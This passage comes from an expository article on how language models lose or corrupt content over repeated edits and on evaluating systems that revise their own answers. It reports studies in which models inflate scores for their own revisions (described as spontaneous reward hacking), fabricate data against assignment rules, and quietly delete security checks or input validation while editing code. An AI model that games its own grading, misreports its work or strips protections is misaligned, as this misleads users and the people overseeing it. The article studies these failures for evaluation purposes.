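Suppose that each edit keeps 98% of the content intact and that no later edit repairs the damage. After n edits, the intact share is 0.98ⁿ, which is 96% after 2 edits, 82% after 10 and 67% after 20. This is the earlier formula for accuracy over repeated passes, with a damage rate of 2% and a repair rate of zero. A repair rate near zero is realistic because a model given only the current version of a ledger usually has no way to detect that an entry of $540 used to be $450. Each edit would have to keep 99.9% of the content intact for 98% to survive 20 edits.

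### DELEGATE-52

These losses are hard to measure because someone normally has to write out the correct result of every edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by pairing each edit with its inverse. One task in its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. The inverse merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would return every document unchanged from such a round trip, making each one a fixed point.

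The benchmark covers 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each of its 310 test cases has real documents of 2,000–5,000 tokens, 5–10 pairs of edits, and 8,000–12,000 tokens of related files that the model doesn't need. The model makes ten round trips (20 interactions), and each interaction is a new session with only the files and one instruction. After each round trip, a program written for that type of document scores the result against the original. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g doesn't.

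The table shows nine of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden large loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
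| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 81% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 97% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. In runs extended to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 and was still declining, though more slowly.

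The averages fall smoothly, but a single document usually loses content suddenly. Depending on the model, round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for 81–97% of the total loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, most runs had no such drop, and judging by the figures, the remaining runs lost about 50 points to such drops. The 98% example therefore describes an average over many documents better than it describes a single file, which may survive several edits intact and then lose much of its content at once.

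This also helps explain why scores after two interactions don't always predict scores after twenty. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first round trip, but GPT-5 went on to have more large failures and finished 16 points behind. A short test can still help identify the best models, since the top five after two interactions were also the top five after twenty, but it is a poor guide to how much a particular model will lose.

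Varied edits damage documents much more than one edit repeated. In a separate test, Laban and colleagues had four models either repeat one edit and its inverse for all ten round trips or rotate among different edits. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 with a single edit and 66.9 with varied ones, and the other three models scored 18–23 points lower with varied edits. This fits the experiments in which texts settled under a repeated request. A new kind of edit can damage parts of the document that the previous edits left intact.

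### Why Python is an exception

Python was the only field in which most models were reliable: 17 of the 19 models preserved Python files almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met the researchers' threshold of 98% after 20 interactions in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured text than with ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues connect this to training, because correct output is easiest to reward where software can check it. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The advantage also extends beyond code. When GPT-5.2 made single round trips, science and engineering files averaged 97.3%, code and configuration files 95.6%, and everyday documents such as recipes 89.9%.

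### Tools, file size and irrelevant files

In the main experiment, models wrote out every changed file in full. The researchers also gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four scored lower after 20 interactions with the tools than without them, even though a short program can move entries without retyping them. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4.

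The models still often used the tools to write out file contents themselves instead of editing with code. GPT-4.1 relied on code alone for 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. With tools, the models also processed two to five times as much input, which may have caused additional errors. Laban and colleagues left out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and they stress that their set-up was not a state-of-the-art agent. The result shows that access to tools isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about a well-designed editor that protects the rest of the file.

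Larger files degraded more. In a test with five types of document, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 interactions with files of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with files of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files from the main experiment raised GPT-5.4's score from 71.5 to 77.8. The improvement was only 0.4 points after two interactions, so a brief test would have missed most of it.

### Deleted and corrupted content

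The researchers counted the items in each document to distinguish deletion from corruption, meaning content that is present but wrong, such as a ledger entry with the wrong amount. If a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine and scores 70%, they attribute 10 points of the loss to deletion and the other 20 to corruption.

By this measure, deletion caused 70–73% of the loss in GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The split is approximate, because a model that drops one ingredient and invents another leaves the count unchanged. Still, it suggests that the errors of better models are harder to notice, since a few altered numbers in a file of the right length look less suspicious than a file that has shrunk.

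### How far the result applies

DELEGATE-52 measures whether content survives an edit followed by its inverse, but users seldom ask for the inverse. A low score also doesn't show which of the two steps went wrong. Many of the tasks reorganize a whole document, which is harder than correcting one paragraph. Nobody reviews the file between edits, so errors that a person might have caught remain.

Other features of the method probably make the scores too high. The instructions specify each task fully, whereas real users are often vague. In about a sixth of the steps checked, the model carried out only part of the instruction, and a partial edit is easier to reverse. The method also excludes requests with no exact inverse, such as "improve the style".

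In response to discussion of the paper, Microsoft Research published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). It describes the work as a controlled test of how well information survives, meant to help explain the gap between strong benchmark results and performance on certain real-world tasks, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

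The scores are also for models from March 2026 or earlier. OpenAI's best result rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, so current models probably lose less. How much less is uncertain, especially over many edits.

### Repeated translation and rephrasing

Meaning can also drift when the request stays the same. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one chain that went through Thai, Llama-3.1-8B started with a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. By round 10, a bus had been fined instead. By round 50, the bus was receiving compensation because a rock had hit it, and by round 100, a small car was receiving the compensation.

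The researchers split each version into factual statements and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original text. On news articles, Llama lost facts more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. Chains that combined several languages and models were even worse, and by the tenth round the original supported only 5–8% of their statements.

Rephrasing in English also lost facts steadily, although the model was instructed to preserve the full meaning. Tighter constraints in the prompt and a lower temperature each reduced the loss in translation. At temperatures close to 0, chains through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stabilized.

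Mohamed and colleagues call the distortion unavoidable, but their low-temperature result suggests a weaker conclusion, that some loss occurred but didn't have to continue. The models had only 7–9 billion parameters and were probably weak in Thai, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about current leading models. The lorry example is still useful because each version reads like a normal news item, so someone who saw only the latest version would have no reason to suspect any distortion.

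### Code that a model keeps extending

Models can preserve a Python file more easily than they can develop it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems that grow in stages, 196 in total. In one problem, the model first writes a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. At each stage, the model receives its own earlier code and the new requirements, but not the previous conversation or the tests.

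No model got through every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all tests in 14.8% of stages. This is a strict measure because each stage must also pass the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Counting only the tests for the new stage, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages.

The researchers also measured how the structure of the code changed. They gave each function a weight,

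weight = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function, which rises with each condition or loop. "Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose, for example, that a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 16, and eight functions of 25 lines with complexity 4. The large function weighs 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 50%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns.

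Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding conditions to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. Average erosion was 0.68 in the models' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 human-maintained Python projects. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the models' code, but the steps aren't equivalent, because each model step adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while the human figures come from sampled changes to existing projects.

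A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid produced cleaner code from the start. It cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages that passed all tests fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The code still generally got worse at later stages, although GPT-5.4's code did improve. The model adds each feature in the most convenient place, and the next feature has to fit around it, so Orlanski and colleagues measured something different from copying errors.

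### Security flaws

A model asked to improve code can remove protections that the code's tests don't cover. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of C and Java code that had passed security checks. GPT-4o revised each one ten times under four kinds of request. The samples averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3–7 and 6.2 in rounds 8–10.

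| Request | Vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- |
| Add features | 158 |
| Make it faster | 124 |
| Improve it (no goal given) | 67 |
| Make it more secure | 38 |

The first row is unsurprising because new features create new places for flaws. The second is more worrying because those prompts asked the model to keep the code's behavior the same. In one case, GPT-4o removed a memory bounds check in the first round to save time. Even when asked to improve security, the model introduced flaws, often by replacing standard cryptographic functions with its own.

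Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, using 24 Python and Java programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, an automatic scanner found more vulnerabilities than at the start in 43.7% of the 96 runs. Newer models did much better, although the researchers counted only serious vulnerabilities for them. The share of runs that got worse was 10.5% for GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Because other runs improved, the average number of serious vulnerabilities hardly changed, and for DeepSeek it fell slightly.

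However, the scanner misses some losses. When a user asked for simpler code, one model deleted the function that checked user input. The scanner reported nothing because the remaining code matched none of its vulnerability patterns.

### Editing only the part concerned

The most direct remedy is to send the model only the section that needs editing and have software paste the result back into the otherwise unchanged document. Suppose a report has 20 equal sections and each of 20 edits concerns a different one. If every pass damages 2% of the text it copies, rewriting the whole report each time leaves about 67% intact, while editing one section at a time leaves 98%. The file-size results support this approach, since GPT-5.4 lost much less from short files.

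A local edit can also do worse than a full rewrite. In the bug-fixing experiments, search-and-replace edits broke correct programs more often than whole-file edits. A model that sees only one section may also miss a definition or total elsewhere that must change too. In SlopCodeBench, local changes were part of the problem because models kept adding conditions to a function that needed restructuring. It therefore makes sense to show the model the whole document but let it change only the relevant part, and to plan larger restructurings as separate edits with their own checks.

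### Comparing versions automatically

Ordinary comparison software shows every character that changed, which works well when most of the file should be identical. After a reorganization almost everything has moved, so the check has to cover the content that should have stayed the same. For a ledger, that means comparing the number of entries, the total and each amount, regardless of order. Counting entries alone would catch deletions but miss corrupted values, which are more typical of strong models.

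General similarity scores are a poor substitute for specialized scoring programs. Laban and colleagues compared several such scores with their own programs, using pairs of documents of similar length. The best of them, GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, had a correlation of only 0.47 with the specialized scores. Checking after every edit is worthwhile because most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 came from a few large failures, which are easier to detect than a slow decline.

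Passing an automatic check can give false confidence. Chen and colleagues tried rejecting any revision in which the scanner found a new vulnerability. The scanner's count never rose, but in 20.8% of runs a separate review by Claude Opus 4.5 found more hidden security problems than at the start, compared with 12.5% without the check. If each figure covers 96 runs, that is 20 runs against 12, a difference that could be chance, but the check did not visibly protect against hidden problems.

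The full system reduced the figure to 2.1%. It marks functions that the model must not remove, limits how many lines a revision may change, runs the tests and the scanner, and restores the previous version if repeated attempts fail. With these safeguards, however, about 23% of the requested revisions never went through.

### Restarting from the original

Another way to avoid accumulated damage is to keep the original and a list of the changes wanted, then apply them all in one pass, so that each part of the document goes through the model only once. But a combined request is harder. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0% on tasks that required one kind of operation, such as sorting or classifying, and 82.6% on tasks that required five. The 82.6% is still better than the 74.4% it scored after five round trips in a row, but the tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

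Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three revisions before a person reviews the code. They didn't test whether a review undoes the damage, and vulnerabilities had already appeared in the first rounds, so a limit of three doesn't make the code safe. Going back to the last version that passed a review is more reliable than counting revisions.

When a program has grown over many months, its developers can't usefully return to the original, because it lacks the features added later. They can go back to the version before a bad change, but they can't undo a poor early design without rebuilding everything that depends on it.

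## How to evaluate and report systems that revise their answers

A system that revises its answers produces several answers to each question, so an evaluator has to choose which one to score. That choice can change how systems rank.

### First, last or best

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models wrote complete data-science projects, including code, analysis and a short paper. A grader model marked each project against 26 criteria, and the model that wrote it revised it twice using the marks and comments. In a second condition, the writers had the same time and tool calls for two revisions but got no feedback. The table shows average scores out of 100 from the six models other than the writer.

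| Writer | First version | Two revisions, no feedback | Two revisions with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90 | 92 | 93 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77 | 78 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 81 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 70 | 71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14 | 31 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 45 |

Revision can change how models rank and narrow the gaps between them. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last on first versions but passed GLM-5.3 Flash once it had feedback. DeepSeek started 14 points behind GPT-6 Luna, but finished slightly ahead without feedback and slightly behind with it. In code translation, Kiecker and colleagues saw a large gap close almost completely. Qwen3.5 solved about 30% of the tasks before any repairs and Gemma 4 about 85%, but both levelled off at roughly the same success rate.

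The last version isn't always the best. In Alexander's main experiment, 30 of 147 runs fell below their first score at some point, and 16 ended below it. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) found that a third turn mostly helped reports that had scored low after the second turn and mostly damaged those that had scored moderately or higher. Some of this would happen by chance, since unusually low scores tend to rise on the next measurement.

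If the evaluator uses the answer key to pick the best version and reports its score, no user could get that score, because a user wouldn't know which version to keep. An evaluator may also count a question as solved if any answer so far was right. That score can never fall as the model revises, and even random guessing would raise it. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (2025) treats a rise in this score as evidence that a trained model was solving new problems, but it also reports the shares of answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong on each turn, which are much better evidence.

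### Repairs and damage can cancel out

Here are four invented revision passes, each applied to 1,000 answers of which 700 were right.

| Pass | Repaired | Damaged | Right afterward | p-value (exact McNemar test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 | 700 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 700 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 2 | 712 | 0.004 |
| D | 66 | 54 | 712 | 0.32 |

A and B both leave accuracy at 70%, but A changes whether an answer is correct in 10 cases and B does so in 120. This difference would matter to someone who relied on a particular answer. B also has more potential, because accuracy would rise by six points if we could reliably tell which of its revisions introduce errors and reject them.

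C and D both gain 12 right answers, but the evidence for C is much stronger. McNemar's test shows this by comparing the two answers to each question. If R answers went from wrong to right and D from right to wrong, the usual approximate version, as given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

χ² = (|R − D| − 1)² / (R + D).

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Pass C gives 11²/16 = 7.6 and pass D gives 11²/120 = 1.0. The test ignores questions with the same result both times, since they don't show which version is better. A test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.56 for both passes and miss the gain in C.

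The exact version treats each changed answer as a coin toss. Its p-value is the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the repairs and damage did. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses this version. *FutureBench* (2026) also used it to compare two prompts on the same 902 questions, and found that a "Verify" prompt made all five models less likely to adopt a false answer. The exact and approximate versions can disagree near the significance threshold. In one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the approximate p-value was 0.049 and the exact one was 0.054. Publishing the counts of repairs and damage lets readers run either version.

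McNemar's test checks only whether repairs and damage are out of balance. It can't show that a pass left the answers alone, as B demonstrates, or that the revision request caused the changes, because some answers change when the same prompt runs again. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest in which Claude Opus 5 saw the same 18 flawed problems twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but seven verdicts changed, four away from rejection and three toward it, without any request to revise. Repair and damage counts for a revision request therefore need to be reported alongside the changes that occur when the original prompt is simply rerun.

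### Answer keys and weak first prompts

Some evaluations build in a gain by using the answer key during revision. Huang, Chen and colleagues showed how much early results depended on using the key to decide when to stop revising. In their survey of the field, Kamoi and colleagues found the same flaw in RCI, a method that never revised a right answer on its computer tasks. One test of Reflexion, a method in which a model reflects on failed attempts and tries again, produced the feedback by comparing the answer with the key.

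Other evaluations start from a needlessly poor draft. Kamoi and colleagues point out that some of Self-Refine's prompts for the first draft contained wrong or mismatched examples, while its revision prompts described the task properly. In several studies of harmful text, only the revision prompt asked the model to avoid harm. The RARR method searched the web when correcting a draft but not when writing it. Such a system may still be useful, but its gain doesn't show that the model can correct its best work.

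Their checklist therefore begins with the question that the study is meant to answer.

| Question | What the first answer needs | What to compare the final answer with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a model correct itself using only its own abilities? | A strong prompt, and the same model and information as the revision | The first answer |
| Can a model correct itself with outside information? | A strong prompt, and the same tools or training wherever they could help | The first answer |
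| Does self-correction beat other methods? | No special requirement | Strong alternatives at a similar computational cost |

For all three questions, the checklist rules out answer keys and any other information a real user wouldn't have. It requires studies to report how much data and computation they used if they trained a model. It also recommends measuring the feedback directly, for example by counting how many errors the model detects, because a low final score doesn't reveal whether the model missed the errors or failed to fix them.

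A study that reports no benefit from self-correction must use a strong revision prompt, because a badly worded one could make self-correction look worse than it is. The study must also disclose whether it left out tools that real users would have.

### When a pass repairs only the format

Grading programs usually look for an answer in a fixed form, such as a letter on the last line. If a model works out the right option but reaches its token limit before writing that line, the program marks the question wrong. If the model then gives the letter when asked to review its work, the evaluation counts this as a repair, even though the model had already reached the same answer.

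Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = content + format recovered + format lost.

"Content" is repairs minus damage among questions where the program could read both answers. "Format recovered" counts right answers that replaced unreadable ones. "Format lost" counts right answers that became unreadable, and is shown as a negative number. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and TriviaQA asks short trivia questions. These are some of the results, in percentage points.

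| Model and test | Total change | Content | Format recovered | Format lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |

Almost all of the 9B model's large gain came from format. Revision made the 2B model's readable answers worse, even though its overall score rose. TriviaQA was an exception, with a small gain that came almost entirely from content.

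Format can also make revision look harmful. With an earlier set of prompts and tighter token limits, the 2B model's revisions often hit the limit, and its MMLU score fell by 5.3 points instead of rising by 8.0. Two teams testing the same model on the same questions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about self-correction.

When a model's answer changes from unreadable to right, the model may still have done some new reasoning. To check, Chen and colleagues forced the models to add an answer in a valid format, such as an option letter, to the text they had already written. Where many first answers had been unreadable, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. The 9B model's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3.

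The remaining 5.3 points are unexplained. "Format" may also be too narrow a label when the first answer stopped halfway through a calculation, because finishing the calculation is substantive work even though it doesn't correct an error. The study shows how large the effect can be, but not how often it has distorted published results. In its most extreme case, Tencent's much larger Hy3 gained 27.5 points on MMLU, with a content part of zero. The program couldn't read 49% of Hy3's first answers, which a careful evaluator would notice. Reporting the share of unreadable answers before and after each pass would expose the problem with almost no extra work.

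### The same computation without revision

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls, and seven calls can improve accuracy without any revision. A fair comparison is with the most common answer from seven independent attempts.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made this comparison for three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. Each model wrote 16 independent solutions to each of 150 questions per test. Mirzaei drew groups of different sizes from these solutions and took the majority answer in each group, which gave a curve of accuracy against the number of tokens generated. Mirzaei then compared each method with the point on that curve that used the same number of tokens. These are the results for Self-Refine with the largest model (7 billion parameters).

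| Test | One attempt | Self-Refine | Majority vote at the same cost | Self-Refine minus vote (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | −3.6 points (−6.9 to −0.9) |
| MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | −6.3 points (−11.1 to −2.0) |

Self-Refine used nearly five times as many tokens as one attempt and ended with the same accuracy, so it looks harmless when compared only with the first answer. The comparison with the vote shows that it wasted most of the extra tokens. Across all models, tests and methods, the method did significantly better than the vote in none of the 36 comparisons and significantly worse in ten.

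Mirzaei also found that a revision method can fail to revise anything. Reflexion normally asks the model whether its answer is correct and retries only if the model says no. The smallest model approved every answer, so the method never retried and its score was the score of a single attempt. An evaluation should report how often the revision step ran.

Refinement sometimes beats voting. The method in *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide when to continue refining, instead of making a fixed number of requests to improve. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from the HMMT, a difficult mathematics competition, it beat a vote over 20 samples by 11.7 points with nearly the same number of tokens. For plain self-refinement, *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found gains mainly in models of moderate ability, and they were small relative to the tokens used.

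Alexander ran a similar control on current models by giving each writer the whole budget of time and tool calls in one session, with no feedback. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored within three points of their results after two rounds of feedback. For these models, most of the apparent benefit of feedback came from the chance to do more work. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0 in the single session and 45 with feedback, largely because the graders told it that it had made up its data, against the rules of the assignment. Each writer had only three single sessions, so small differences mean little.

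Majority voting also requires short answers that a program can match. For essays, a comparable baseline would be to generate several independent drafts and have the same judge choose among them.

### Models as judges of their own revisions

When no answer key exists, evaluators often ask a model to score the drafts. If the same model wrote them, its scores can rise from draft to draft even when the text doesn't improve.

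A model's scores for its own answers can rise through repeated revision without the answers getting better. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, in versions now long outdated, translate from Yoruba, score their translations and refine them up to ten times. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher, so the scores could not fall. A graduate student who rated samples from before and after refinement found no measurable improvement. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale at the start and by 14.6 after ten passes.

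One source sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's first translation had "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and the human rater and GPT-4 both scored it −11, where 0 is perfect. After two refinements, the translation had "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human rater still scored it −11, but GPT-4 now scored it 0.

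Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found the same problem in essays. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. GPT-3.5 revised and scored 23 college application essays over five rounds, and people rated the essays using the same criteria. GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

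A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ratings. The original judge's scores also no longer differed significantly from the human ratings when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. The shared history seems to have caused much of the inflation. Giving the judge a new conversation is an easy precaution, though it won't remove errors that the author and judge share.

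In Alexander's results, current models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher on average than the other graders did. The gap was 37 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored their own projects lower than the other graders did, by 3 and 7 points respectively. Part of this reflects general leniency, because the models that favored their own work also tended to give everyone high marks.

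Average scores from graders other than the writer also rose, from 58 to 73, so the gains weren't just from writers overrating their own work. But no people rated the projects, and the writers knew the marking criteria, so part of the gain may have come from satisfying the criteria rather than from better research.

Model judges can also miss serious errors. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that seven model graders had scored 95 on average. When the fault was fabricated data, six graders gave the project zero, but Haiku gave it 100. Replacing the main finding with a wrong one lowered the average only to 92. This was one project, but it shows that a rising score doesn't rule out a false conclusion.

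Scores also vary when the project has not changed. The same grader's three scores for the same project differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the score changes in the final round were no larger than the grader's own variation. An evaluator should score each version several times, use judges from more than one developer, and have people rate a sample without telling them which version came later.

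### What this means for tests of behavior

In many tests, evaluators ask a model a question once and treat the reply as a fact about the model, for example that it refuses a certain request or holds a certain moral view. But the reply may change if they ask again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model at first refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and that each repetition turns 3% of the remaining refusals into compliance and never the reverse. After ten repetitions, the model would refuse only about 70 of the requests, so its measured refusal rate could be 95% or about 70%, depending on how many times the test script repeats each request.

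The surrounding conversation can affect a model's answers as much as the question does. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), eight models averaged 92% on tasks given in a single message and 55% when the tasks came up in a multi-turn conversation. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) found that models took up more corrections in later turns when the user edited the model's reply directly than when the user sent the same correction as a new message.

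A behavior test should fix every message in advance, including the wording and number of follow-ups. A neutral follow-up helps separate the effect of pressure from the effect of asking again. The results should give the share of each kind of answer after every turn and the number of changes in both directions. Findings from one turn shouldn't be generalized to long conversations.

### What to publish

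A report on a system that revises its answers should include:

- **Prompts.** Give the exact text of the first prompt, the revision request, any critique prompt and the judge's instructions. State what information each one contains, including tests or labels.
- **Passes.** Give the number allowed, the number that ran and the stopping rule. Say whether the score belongs to the first, last or best answer, and how the system chose it.
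- **History sent.** State whether each call received only the latest draft or also earlier drafts, feedback and hidden reasoning.
- **Decoding settings.** List the temperature, seed, reasoning effort and token limit, and note any setting that the service ignores. Run the whole procedure more than once, because batching on a shared server can change outputs even at temperature 0.
- **Model version and dates.** Give the full version name, the provider and the dates of the runs.
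- **Budget.** Report the tokens, tool calls and time used, with a baseline at the same cost. In Alexander's experiment, 24 of the 26 revisions that broke a working project came from sessions in which the writer ran out of time or tool calls.
- **Every intermediate output.** Publish the drafts, critiques and judges' scores, so that others can regrade them and look for cycles or unreadable answers.
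- **Repair and damage counts.** For each pass, give the number of answers that went from wrong to right, went from right to wrong, stayed right and stayed wrong. Count unreadable answers separately, and give the same figures for a rerun without the revision request.
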